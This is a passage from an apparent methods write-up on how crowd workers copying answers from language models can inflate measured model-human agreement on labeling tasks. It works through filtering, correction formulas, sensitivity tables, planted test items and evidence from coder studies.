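Suppose ten of 100 workers copy their labels from a close relative of the tested model, and the tested model matches those labels on 95% of items. The other 90 workers are honest. The tested model matches 30 of them on 85% of items, 30 on 70% and 30 on 55%, so its true agreement is 70%. With all 100 workers included, it scores 72.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. A researcher who drops everyone the model matches on more than 80% of items removes all ten copiers but also 30 honest workers. The score then falls to 62.5%, which is 7.5 points too low.

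The same thing happens on a smaller scale even if the honest workers don't differ at all. Suppose nobody copied from a model, each worker labels 20 items, and the model has a 70% chance of matching any worker on any item. By luck, it will match about 11% of the workers on 17 or more items. Dropping those workers lowers the measured agreement from 70% to 68%.

Filtering can also distort the human answers. If models tend to share the moral views of some groups more than others, filtering removes the most people from those groups, and the remaining answers no longer represent the population the researcher sampled.

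The method of Zhang and colleagues is less strict, because a worker can match the model often and still score well if she disagrees with it on the same items as other workers do. It would still remove Eve. Screening on evidence other than the answers, such as pasted text or impossibly fast responses, avoids selecting workers by their opinions but misses copiers who leave no such traces.

### Working backwards from the measured score

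Instead of removing workers, a researcher can keep all the labels and correct the score. Solving the inflation formula for true agreement gives:

true agreement = [measured agreement − c · a(M,G)] / (1 − c)

If measured agreement is 0.775, c is 0.30 and a(M,G) is 0.95, the formula gives (0.775 − 0.285) / 0.70 = 0.70, the true agreement in the running example. If the researcher wrongly assumes that c is 0.10, the formula gives 0.756, which still includes most of the inflation. If the researcher assumes that c is 0.30 when there was no contamination, the formula lowers a correct 0.775 to 0.70.

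The researcher can measure a(M,G) by giving both models the same items, provided that G is still available. The contamination rate is harder to establish, and so is the identity of G. It is therefore better to report a range of results than a single corrected score:

| Assumed contamination rate | G is a close relative, a(M,G) = 0.95 | G is an unrelated model, a(M,G) = 0.85 | G matches M less often than people do, a(M,G) = 0.75 |
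|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.05 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.778 |
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| 0.45 | 0.632 | 0.714 | 0.795 |

For rates up to 0.10, the corrected scores are within about two points of the measured score. At higher rates, the corrected score depends heavily on the choice of G. In the last column, the correction raises the score because contamination by a dissimilar model had lowered it.

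Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) describes two versions for a different kind of contamination, which occurs in experiments on social networks. The first calculates a corrected estimate for every combination of plausible values, as in the table. The second gives each unknown a probability distribution, draws values from it many times, and summarizes the corrected estimates. Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.10, and G is equally likely to be the close relative or the unrelated model. The median corrected score is then 0.769, and 95% of the results lie between about 0.757 and 0.775. This summary is easier to read than a table, but it doesn't show how much the answer depends on the chosen distributions.

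Both versions assume that workers copy at random. In the earlier example, where workers copied 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, measured agreement was 0.805. Adjusting it with the correct overall copying rate of 0.30 gives 0.743, which is still more than four percentage points too high. A researcher who suspects this pattern should correct easy and hard items separately. The formula also applies only to single labels, not to majority votes.

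### Estimating the contamination rate with planted items

A researcher can sometimes estimate from the labels what share of them the model G wrote. The survey must include some questions on which G gives an answer that almost no person would give, and some equally easy questions on which G gives the popular answer.

On the first kind, copiers and a few careless or unusual workers give the unpopular answer. On the second kind, copiers give the popular answer, so only the careless or unusual workers give the unpopular one. If the unpopular answer gets 5% of the labels on the first kind and 3% on the second, we can estimate c as the difference, which is two percentage points.

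The truck seller scenario, where three models contradicted three unanimous annotators, may be an example of the first kind, but a researcher would need answers from more than three people to confirm it. The scenario about shaving an elder's beard may be another, because GPT-4o-mini rated it far more harshly than people did.

With 1,000 labels of each kind, the estimate would be uncertain by nearly two points either way, and by more if a few workers supplied many of the labels. It would also be too low for the whole survey if workers answer obvious questions themselves and copy only on difficult ones, or if they reject the model's answer because it looks odd. But a planted item can be specific to one candidate model, which makes a match harder to explain as ordinary agreement.

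### Signs of circularity and what else could cause them

Researchers working with existing data can't add planted items. They can look for patterns that circularity would produce, but each pattern could also have other causes.

| Pattern | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| A few workers account for most of the model's extra agreement | They hold views similar to the model's, or the researcher picked them out because they happened to match it |
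| One model family scores higher than the rest | That family predicts people better |
| Models score lower on comparable labels from before late 2022 | Opinions have changed, or the earlier study recruited different people |

The first pattern fits what researchers know about how workers use models. Sehgal and colleagues calculate that excluding the heaviest 5% of users would cut the share of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. Those workers are hard to identify, and their approval records don't help, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Even when the instructions banned AI, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions they had decided on. If suspicious workers also show independent signs of model use, such as pasted text, copying becomes a more likely explanation for their agreement than similar views.

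Whether one model family matches the human labels better than others is weak evidence about circular agreement. Among the more capable judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Contamination could therefore raise every leading model's score by a similar amount and leave no family ahead. A better test is to compare a family's lead across datasets. If OpenAI's models lead on labels from online workers but not on labels from supervised participants who answered the same questions, the lead is less likely to come from predicting people better.

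Researchers can check for circular agreement by comparing how well a model matches recent labels and labels from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few workers could have copied from a chatbot. But a current model may match recent labels better because it learned from recent text and opinions have changed. Training can also hide circularity if the model has seen the old questions and their published answers, because this inflates its score on the old labels.

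Asking the model is unlikely to rule this out. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a test of whether three models could recall published survey results. When the models could answer "unknown", they declined to recall the figures in all 180 attempts. When the researchers removed that option, two models gave estimates that were off by about seven points on average, slightly better than their estimates when the survey wasn't mentioned. In another test, the models named the correct source of a survey in 30 of 90 replies. The paper concludes that the models didn't reproduce the published tables but may still have learned approximate results.

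A stronger design would ask two groups from the same population the same questions in the same month, one online and one in a room without access to a model. Changes in opinion and exposure to old data would then affect both groups' results equally. People may answer differently when a researcher is present, but this should not favor models related to G in particular.

### Evidence that much of the agreement is real

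Models can agree closely with people who almost certainly didn't copy a model's answers, such as the three researchers who labeled political texts for the study by Nakamura and colleagues. They worked separately, without discussing difficult cases or consulting outside information. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

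| | Agreement among the three people | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The right-hand column leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13 models, which did worse. The other 12 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. Circularity can't explain this pattern, because no model supplied the human labels.

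The models also responded to clearer instructions much as people did. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with those people, but two of the weaker models got worse.

The study also includes an indirect check for copying by paid workers. The researchers hired 165 people online, blocked copying and pasting, and had each label 20 texts. These workers agreed with the three coders considerably less than most of the models did. If most of the workers had copied from a capable model, they should have agreed with the coders about as well as the models did. The result doesn't rule out a small amount of copying, which careless answers from other workers could easily hide.

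The study's instructions could have increased agreement between people and models. The researchers wrote them with help from GPT-5.5, then checked them against the original articles. Such instructions might be easier for a model to process correctly, and they might lead people toward the model's interpretation. However, the main findings held for three studies that had their own detailed instructions.

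The evidence is weaker for moral opinions. Only one of the 14 tasks was about moral rhetoric, and in that task the coders had to recognize a moral argument, not say whether they accepted it. The three coders were also doctoral students in political science, who can agree with models for reasons that don't extend to the public, such as similar reading habits. Average agreement can also be similar even when models depart from human answers in the same ways. This happened on the texts that divided the three coders, where models agreed with each other more often than with people.
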